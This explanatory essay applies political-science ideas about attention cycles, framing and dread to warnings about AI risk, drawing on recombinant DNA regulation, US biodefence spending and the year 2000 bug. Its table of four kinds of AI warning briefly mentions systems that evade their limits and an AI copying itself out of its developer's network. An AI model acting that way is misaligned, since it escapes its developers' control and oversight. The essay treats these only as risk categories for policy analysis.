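# Why alarm about AI risk rises and falls, and how warnings are framed for legislators

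## How attention to a danger rises and falls

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have reached legislators in waves. Public alarm rose in 2023, a political retreat followed in 2024 and 2025, and alarm returned to the US Congress in autumn 2026. Concern about pollution, poverty and nuclear power has risen and fallen in a similar way. Political scientists have described how such waves rise and what remains after they pass, and psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten people more than deadlier ones do. Their concepts make it possible to compare one scare with another, and to ask whether it matters if a speaker warns a legislator about lost jobs, an engineered germ, a machine that nobody can stop, or human extinction.

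### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account comes from an American economist, Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is important and continues. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. Downs divided it into five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in this order:

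1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after a dramatic series of events. With the alarm comes what Downs called euphoric enthusiasm, a confidence that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People then realise the cost. A solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. Downs's example is smog, which comes from cars that millions of people want to drive.
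4. Intense interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and some get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue drifts, with occasional returns of interest.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. Unemployment caused by AI would fit this description well, but the risk of human extinction fits it poorly, because nobody has yet suffered from extinction and it would kill everyone.

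The facts about AI also change faster than those in Downs's examples. He held that public perception of most crises follows the attention cycle more than real conditions, and that conditions are usually worse before the public notices than afterwards. AI systems have grown more capable over the years, so the danger may well be greater in a later wave of alarm than in an earlier one. Renewed alarm could then be a reasonable response to new facts, and counting headlines would not show whether it was that or the ordinary cycle.

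Opinion polls measure both concern and salience, which are easily confused. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about an issue. Salience is how much the issue weighs with them unprompted, for example when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem. The two diverged on the environment, the issue Downs wrote about. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of environmental polling and found that pollution had largely disappeared from answers to open questions about the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. So a legislator who reads that most voters worry about AI still does not know whether it will affect how any of them vote.

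Legislative attention is a third quantity, which researchers measure by hearings, bills and floor time. It can rise while salience stays low, because a committee can hold a hearing on a subject that few voters mention.

### What stays behind

Critics of Downs usually object that many issues do not fade as he described, and that a burst of attention can change government for decades. Downs accepted part of this, writing that agencies and programmes begun during the surge almost always persist, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. The office's successor closed in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme the original office launched, still exists.

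Several studies have directly tested Downs's propositions, and Gupta (2015) summarises them in a handbook chapter. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. Two-thirds of the events in environmental policy, for instance, fell in the 1970s. Activity declined after the peak but did not return to its old level. Across five policy areas, it averaged 66 per cent more after the peak decade than before.

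That average is less reliable than it looks. The last "decade" in the data runs to mid-1982, which inflates the later counts. Transportation peaked in the 1960s, and its 22 later events came at a slower yearly rate than those before the peak. The five areas also exclude housing, which peaked in the 1940s and then averaged about as many events per decade as in the 1930s. The rise is much clearer in defence and welfare. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what the agency does.

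Peters and Hogwood compared the same record with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four. The government moved first only in social welfare. Decades are a coarse unit, and Peters and Hogwood call the result tentative, but the order is roughly what one would expect if officials respond to the public.

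Their most useful point for AI is that Downs left it unclear whether his third stage, when people discover the cost of a solution, comes before or after a law has passed. If it comes before, the alarm may fade and leave nothing behind. If it comes after, an agency already exists, with a budget and with staff and clients who have reasons to defend it. Whether the alarm has a lasting effect therefore depends largely on whether legislators act during the months of enthusiasm.

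The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to produce electricity too cheap to meter, and two decades later they were just as firmly convinced that it was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones attributed the long calm in between to a policy monopoly, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as a stable set of conditions that controls both how an issue is defined and institutional access to it. Policy changes little while the monopoly lasts and can change abruptly when it breaks.

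The first burst of attention to nuclear power left a durable institution, as the objection to Downs suggests it would. Congress gave the subject to one joint committee and one Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. This arrangement lasted until the 1970s, when Congress split the commission and abolished the committee. But the institution had a stake in the industry's growth, and the fact that a wave of attention leaves an institution behind does not show that the institution makes anyone safer.

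### From attention to law

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why some surges of attention produce laws and others do not. Kingdon, a political scientist, described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The first is conditions that officials have come to regard as problems. The second is proposals, which specialists often work on for years before anybody asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period when the three come together. Kingdon called the people who spend time and money on joining them policy entrepreneurs.

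On this account, attention is necessary but not enough to get a law passed. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention to a new problem can shift dramatically, but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, says that a small group can still get an item onto the agenda, though issues that reach the broader public are more likely to receive immediate attention.

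A disaster can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, used the term "focusing event" for an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and reaches the public and policymakers at the same time. Officials and industry therefore lose the head start they would otherwise have in explaining what happened. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so proposals already existed, as Kingdon's account requires. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

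After a member of the US Congress introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees according to its subject. The committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Cahn, in *Institutional and Noninstitutional Actors in the Policy Process*, attributes chairs' disproportionate influence to this control of the agenda. In the House the majority's leaders then choose which bills reach the floor, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Bills that haven't passed both chambers when the two-year Congress ends expire and must be reintroduced. Only a few in a hundred become law, though some others pass as parts of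 larger bills, such as the annual defence authorisation.

One willing committee chair can hold a hearing, but passing a law requires consent at every stage of the legislative process. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson therefore expect public priorities to show up more strongly where there are fewer institutional obstacles. A run of hearings on AI is good evidence that legislators have noticed the subject, but much weaker evidence that a law is coming.

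### Frames and dread

Most warnings about AI concern something that has not happened yet, or has happened only on a small scale, so the speaker has to choose an example. That choice is a form of framing. In the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four. It also directs attention away from what it leaves out, and Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the content.

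Entman illustrated the effect of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence the audience, because people bring their own ideas to what they read. This caution applies to every claim about AI messaging.

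Dangers also differ in how much fear they cause for a given number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) found that laypeople's ratings of risk depended heavily on dread, a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. A second cluster, unfamiliarity, covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely related to perceived risk and to the wish for strict regulation. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths much more closely, ranked it twentieth. These were ratings by private citizens, however, and legislators who share the public's dread also need a bill they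 can support.

### Four kinds of AI warning

Most public warnings about AI concern one of the four dangers in the table: lost jobs, misuse, loss of control and human extinction. Misuse means that a person does harm with the help of an AI system, for example by making a weapon or attacking a network. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

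| Warning | Who suffers | Who is to blame | Evidence available today | Law that would answer it | Likely owner in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Workers in exposed occupations | Employers and the firms that sell them AI | Payroll data, layoff notices | Retraining, wage insurance, notice of layoffs | Labour committees; Department of Labor |
| Misuse | Victims of an attack, possibly in large numbers | The attacker, then the developer | Trials of people working with and without AI; reports of real attacks | Model testing, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, criminal penalties | Homeland security, health and judiciary committees; the matching departments |
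| Loss of control | Anyone who depends on systems that the AI can reach | The developer, though it intended no harm | Records of tests and incidents in which systems evaded limits | Outside audits, incident reports, security rules | Commerce and science committees; Department of Commerce |
| Extinction | Everyone | Competing developers, and governments that do not restrain them | Arguments, forecasts and surveys of experts | Limits on building the most capable systems, probably by treaty | No obvious owner |

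The rows overlap because extinction is an outcome, while misuse and loss of control are causes. A speaker can warn of extinction from an engineered pandemic or from machines that escape human control. A speaker who mentions only extinction has defined a problem, in Entman's terms, but left listeners to supply the cause.

Misuse is easier to raise with a legislative committee than other AI risks. People have long dreaded biological weapons, the threat involves a human villain, and several agencies already work on it. Researchers can also measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI system than with other means such as a web search. Job losses fall under an existing committee and can be described with familiar statistics, but they inspire less dread, and the remedies are expensive in the way that Downs's third stage describes. Loss of control is less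 familiar, and the culprit is a company that meant no harm. Extinction should score highest on Slovic's scale of dread, but warnings about it are also the hardest to accept because they rest on a chain of argument with no past case to examine. A legislator who is convinced may also have no committee to take the issue to.

All of this holds before anyone weighs the evidence for a particular danger, so the choice of example might matter on its own. The choice also affects what a law would cover. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for a terrorist to obtain a virus but would do very little to stop an AI system from copying itself out of its developer's network.

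## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s biochemists in California learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. By 1977 scientists had paused some of this work worldwide, one American city had imposed its own moratorium, and Congress was considering several bills. Yet the technique had not hurt anybody, and there had been no focusing event. The alarm began with the researchers themselves and faded after many of them changed their minds.

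### The feared accident

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to find out whether *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would copy the virus's DNA. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells grown in a dish resemble tumour cells. When Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", and that Berg postponed the bacterial part of the experiment in the autumn. Donald Fredrickson took part in some of the history he describes, as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of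 biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

The accident that Pollack and others feared required several steps, and nobody knew how likely any of them was. A researcher would put a gene for a toxin, or DNA from a tumour virus, into *E. coli*. A laboratory worker would then swallow or inhale the bacteria, which was easy to imagine because researchers still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. The bacteria would have to survive in the worker's gut or pass the new DNA to other bacteria there. Bacteria carrying the DNA would then have to spread to other people, and the DNA would have to work well enough in its new setting to cause disease.

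By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard of this at a conference in June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do it. He and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) as a letter in *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early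 1975. They wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar and what it left out

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. The organisers admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how an injured worker might sue the scientists, and one of them suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the participants determined to agree on their own rules. Only four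 or five people voted against the organisers' statement the next day, but they included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

The main principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk. The statement defined four levels, from minimal risk, for which ordinary laboratory rules such as no eating or smoking were enough, to high risk, which called for air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Berg and colleagues also recommended biological containment, meaning the use of weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They wanted scientists to keep deferring work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA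 Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules.

The statement does not cover weapons or the alteration of human genes. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had set both subjects aside when he opened the conference. A plausible reason for leaving out weapons is that they had become less of a worry. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that fear of deliberate misuse had been prominent in the 1950s and 1960s but was easing by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress on a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) marked the coincidence in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

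The organisers framed the problem, in Entman's sense, as a laboratory accident, which made the remedy better containment. This framing allowed scientists who disagreed about much else to reach a decision in three and a half days. It also left questions that later research could settle, because an experiment can measure whether a bacterium survives in the gut but cannot show whether people should alter human genes. Even on containment, though, the participants' knowledge was limited. When a British specialist in gut infections asked which members of one panel had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted they had little.

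The narrow frame did not address deliberate misuse or public participation. The Soviet Union joined the weapons convention and then secretly engineered germs that resisted antibiotics, one of the things the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to make. Rules for university laboratories could not have prevented that. The public also had no part in the decision. Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for public participation, but the participants did not formally discuss it. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, complaining that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". When the Academy held a public forum on the research in March 1977, protesters sang "We Shall Not Be Cloned", an objection that better air filters could not address.

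### The Cambridge hearings

The NIH published its full guidelines in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (air locks, protective clothing and showers), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. An EK1 experiment used K-12, an *E. coli* strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and that rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to use altered strains of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. But the guidelines applied only to research funded by the NIH, so a private company could ignore them. The penalty for breaking them was loss of the grant.

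Harvard University was then planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, a local weekly ran an exposé, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings for 23 June and 7 July 1976. The city council took up the subject two years after the scientists' letter, because of a particular building in its own city. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, do not understand the scientists' abbreviations.

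At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, and later extended it by three months. It also created an Experimentation Review Board. The city manager decided against a board that mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, and appointed nine people, none of them research scientists. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) welcomed the public debate but complained that the moratorium did not cover the supposedly less dangerous work already under way at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The organization's Boston group wanted a national halt that would include biological warfare research.

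The board reported in December and recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. In February 1977 the council agreed and passed an ordinance, the first local law of its kind in the country. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous. Institutions in Cambridge now had to prepare a manual of their procedures, among other duties, and the rules applied whoever funded the work. Some other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, followed with rules of their own, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that no federal, state or local proposal became law.

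People at the hearing had raised broad fears, including fears of monsters, but the ordinance dealt with containment, much as Asilomar had. The citizens on the board accepted the scientists' definition of the problem and asked for somewhat stricter precautions.

### The bills that failed

Congress had two reasons to act. The guidelines did not cover industry, and universities feared that every city would write different rules. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that there would be some federal law, and described its strictness and how closely Congress would oversee the research itself as the open questions. A House science subcommittee held twelve days of hearings between March and September 1977.

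Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, by the count in the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and other counts reach sixteen. The three approaches that mattered most differed in who would hold power:

| Proposal | Who would regulate | State and local rules |
|---|---|---|
| NIH staff draft | The federal government, under temporary provisions | Federal law would override them |
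| Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | A new commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, with power to license laboratories, send inspectors and impose fines of up to $10,000 a day | Could be stricter |
| House bill, 1978 | The existing health department | Federal law would override them |

People who wanted a federal law disagreed about whether it should preempt, or override, state and local laws. Kennedy wanted to leave cities free to go further, while Harvard lobbied hard for preemption after its experience in Cambridge. When an amendment weakened the preemption language in a bill by Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee, Harvard withdrew its support, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that a congressional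 aide called the House bill of 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many scientists had asked for a law in the spring of 1977 because they preferred one national standard to a patchwork. Once they saw Kennedy's commission, they campaigned against it. That year, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, the series that had first asked the Academy for a study, signed a letter opposing the legislation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was an especially effective witness for this side. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions and had stopped some of his own experiments, but by 1977 he was writing that work with K-12 was safe. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the bills were advancing just as some of those who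 had first raised the alarm decided the research could be done safely.

Kennedy abandoned his own bill in September 1977. The House bill of 1978 cleared its committees but never came to a floor vote, and no bill passed either chamber. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been recognized and proposals were ready, but political support had gone. Nearly three years had passed between the scientists' letter and the main Senate bill. Because there had been no accident, legislators had little evidence except what experts told them, and by the time they had a bill, the experts were less worried.

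### Why the alarm faded

New evidence, the usual explanation for why alarm faded, accounts for much of the decline. Two British researchers had presented data at Asilomar suggesting that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. The same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so *E. coli* would usually fail to make a working product from them.

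In the most direct test, NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected. But this result was published only in 1979, after the bills had failed, so it can't explain why Congress dropped them.

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright argues that policy did not simply follow the facts. Much remained uncertain, she says, and scientists presented the evidence selectively while lobbying against legislation. The Falmouth conclusion was about epidemics caused by K-12. It did not rule out illness in a laboratory worker or cover the other bacteria that researchers would soon want to use. Wright's account fits the timing in Congress better than the view that policy followed the facts, but it doesn't show that the lower risk estimates were wrong, and later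 experience has supported them.

Money also mattered, though probably more after 1978 than before. In 1977 researchers copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria, and opponents of the Kennedy bill were already promoting future medicines. The larger commercial changes came in 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism and Congress let universities patent federally funded inventions. These came too late to kill the bills but coincided with the rapid loosening of the guidelines in the early 1980s. All of this depended on there being no accident, because a single sick technician with an engineered bacterium in her gut would have made Curtiss's letter worthless.

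The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, suggests in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the prospect of a new regulatory agency and the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines may have delayed the change. By about 1982 the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to committees at research institutions.

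### Exaggerated alarm or successful caution

Those who think the alarm was exaggerated can point out that the feared bacterium never appeared, and that the controversy took up half of the NIH director's working time for more than two years. The restrictions also slowed research into whether they were necessary. The polyoma experiment, for instance, had to wait for a P4 laboratory.

Walters defends the caution, arguing that in 1973 or 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm. He estimates that it delayed the field by two or three years at most. Berg also came to think that the technology owed some of its success to early caution, according to the National Library of Medicine. Both views depend on what would have happened without the pause. The absence of disasters since then can't settle that question, because a harmless technique and a dangerous one under good containment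 would have left the same record. Fredrickson therefore wanted people judging Asilomar to disregard both the absence of disasters and the benefits that followed.

A short pause on work with toxin genes and tumour viruses seems reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974. The claim that caution won public trust is weaker, at least for the first years. Fredrickson himself describes half a decade of recrimination after Asilomar, and the Cambridge hearings might not have happened without the scientists' warning.

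### What survived

The guidelines and the advisory committee outlasted the alarm, and both were created without an act of Congress. In 1980 and 1981 several scientists, including some of Asilomar's organisers, proposed abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee, to which he had already added members from outside science. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting their production plans for review.

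In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him. In the mid-1980s the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy, one of the subjects that the Asilomar conference had set aside. The NIH ended the committee's case-by-case reviews in 2019 and gave it a broader advisory role, while local biosafety committees continued to apply the guidelines.

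Cambridge kept its ordinance as well. In November 1980, two weeks after the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans for a plant in the city, the council passed Vellucci's motion to revive its citizens' board to consider manufacturing (McKibben, 1980). The city extended its rules to commercial work the following year, and Biogen still came. Cambridge Day credits the hearings for the biotechnology boom in nearby Kendall Square. Clear rules may have helped, but the companies also wanted to be near MIT.

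## Germ weapons and the year 2000 bug: two warnings Washington acted on

Congress gave up on regulating recombinant DNA in the 1970s after many experts stopped fearing it. Two decades later it acted quickly on two other warnings. A single spending law of October 1998 paid for a civilian stockpile of medicines against a germ attack and set aside $3.35 billion to repair government computers that might fail on 1 January 2000. Neither disaster had happened yet, so legislators again had to rely on other people's estimates.

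### From the Tokyo subway to the White House

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening thousands. The Los Angeles Times (2000) described the attack as the most powerful catalyst for American fears of a new kind of terrorism. Sarin is a chemical, though, and specialists disagreed about what the attack meant for germ weapons. In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, the historian Susan Wright (2006) reconstructed the debate from documents and nine interviews. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, believed the sect had crossed a threshold. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, told a Senate subcommittee that Aum had also tried and failed to make a biological weapon, despite having almost unlimited money.

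The historical record supported Leitenberg. A study that Wright cites examined 269 claims that somebody had used biological agents in the twentieth century. It found five cases in which terrorists had used them or tried to. Only one harmed anybody, when a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984, and nobody died. The subcommittee's staff nevertheless wrote in March 1996 that the only doubt about an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was its timing. Later that year Congress authorised $42.6 million, mostly to train and equip emergency teams.

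The alarm grew in November 1997. William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Experts later said he had exaggerated a hundredfold. That month Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a novel in which a scientist infects New Yorkers with a cross between smallpox and an insect virus that destroys nerves. Preston had consulted Richard Danzig, a former navy official, and William Patrick, who had once developed germ weapons for the US Army. Both men already wanted Washington to take germ attacks more seriously.

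According to his memoir, *My Life*, President Clinton heard of the novel a few weeks later, in December, when he asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said it was possible and recommended the book. Clinton read it and asked several people what they thought, including Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, according to the 2001 book *Germs*, quoted in Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Clinton that the plot was theoretically plausible.

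In March 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on terrorism, called about forty senior officials to a secret tabletop exercise, where they talked through how they would respond to an invented virus spreading through California and the Southwest. Clarke demanded to know what each department would do, and the officials had few answers. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had told Clarke to frighten the cabinet, because departments that did not care about the danger would spend the money on something else. The exercise tested whether the government could cope with such a virus but did not address whether anyone could make one.

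On 10 April Clinton met seven experts, with cabinet members looking on. A photograph in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) shows Lederberg and Venter among them. Clinton asked whether the danger was real, and they assured him it was. Their agreement counts for less as evidence because Lederberg, Venter and a third participant had helped Clarke choose the group. One member also worked for a company that hoped to make smallpox vaccine. The experts then asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

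In June Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million more for the coming year, including $51 million for the stockpile, and Congress approved most of the request. The health department's spending on defence against germ attacks rose from $15.9 million to $173.1 million in one year. In January 1999 Clinton requested $10 billion for counterterrorism. According to Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*, $1.4 billion of this was for protection against chemical and biological attacks. Congress raised the health department's share above his request.

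### How much the novel mattered

Some writers treat the novel as the cause of the programme. Time quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote in 2006 that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of having read" it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) says the administration's fears began when the book joined the president's reading list. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) is more careful, calling the policy "apparently inspired, at least in part," by fiction.

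The evidence suggests that novels were only part of the reason for Clinton's interest in germ weapons. When two reporters asked him in January 1999 how he had become interested, he first mentioned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo attack and other acts of terrorism, then Soviet weapons and computer hackers, and then novels (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, 1999). A president has reasons to play down the influence of a thriller, so his own account isn't conclusive. But Salon (1997) reported in December 1997 that the government had already spent three years and millions of dollars on studies and urban war games. And on 1 January 1998, within days of Clinton's conversation with Venter, a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended that hospitals stockpile antidotes.

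Clinton said he was already worried about an altered smallpox virus when Venter told him about the book. But he published that account in 2004, and the question he remembered asking closely resembles the novel's plot. The novel probably led the president to spend more time on the subject in early 1998, but officials already wanted a larger programme, and some of the proposals for it already existed.

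Few of the sceptics reached the president. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained in 1997 that the spending was not based on a sound assessment of the threat. Paul Pillar of the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the focus on exotic weapons diverted money from defending against more likely kinds of attack. The publicity may even have done harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a letter that his group had become aware of germ and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying they were easy to make.

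### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The Los Angeles Times (2005) counted at least four letters, and five people died. This was an unusually direct focusing event, because legislators were among the targets and one Senate office building stayed closed for about three months. The stockpile that Congress had funded in 1998 supplied antibiotics to people who might have inhaled spores.

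The health department's budget for defence against germ attacks then rose about tenfold in one year, from roughly $300 million to about $3 billion. Congress also made it a crime, in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. An act of June 2002 required laboratories to register their most dangerous germs and the FBI to check the people who handled them. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy new drugs and vaccines. Clinton had pointed out in 1999 that such products had no market, and BioShield promised their makers a buyer. The Senate approved BioShield by 99 votes to none.

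But the letters did not confirm the earlier scenario. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the attack killed far fewer people than the officials in Clarke's exercise had imagined. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism specialist, came closer in 1999, when he warned that a deliberately small attack could cause enormous fear. In 2008 the FBI named the sender as Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and an expert panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

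Much of the new money nevertheless went on defences against smallpox, which is contagious, including enough vaccine for every American. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that smallpox had become the experts' chief concern because routine vaccination had ended in 1972 and a Soviet defector had described a vast weapons programme. The vaccine would be valuable in a smallpox attack but useless against anthrax. The expansion of research also gave more scientists access to dangerous germs, which is a worry if the FBI was right that Ivins, a scientist with such access, mailed the anthrax.

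### Two missing digits

The other warning concerned the ordinary programming habit of storing only the last two digits of a year. This saved space in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was expensive. Programmers expected new machines and software to replace their work long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but much of it stayed in use.

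Suppose a pension program calculates the age of a woman born in 1945. In 1999 it subtracts 45 from 99 and correctly gets 54. In 2000 it subtracts 45 from 00 and gets minus 45. The program might then stop, reject her record, or drop the minus sign and treat her as 45, too young for a pension. The error spreads if the program sends the wrong number to another computer.

The repair was simple in principle. Programmers could find every two-digit year and put "19" or "20" in front of it. The New York Review of Books called this a huge and tedious job because dates were buried in so many places. A cheaper method was to have the program read low numbers as years in the 2000s and high numbers as years in the 1900s. Either way, programmers could check their work by setting a computer's clock forward and running the software. Checking was much harder for the billions of chips inside medical devices,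 factory controls and other equipment, which were the main source of fears of general collapse.

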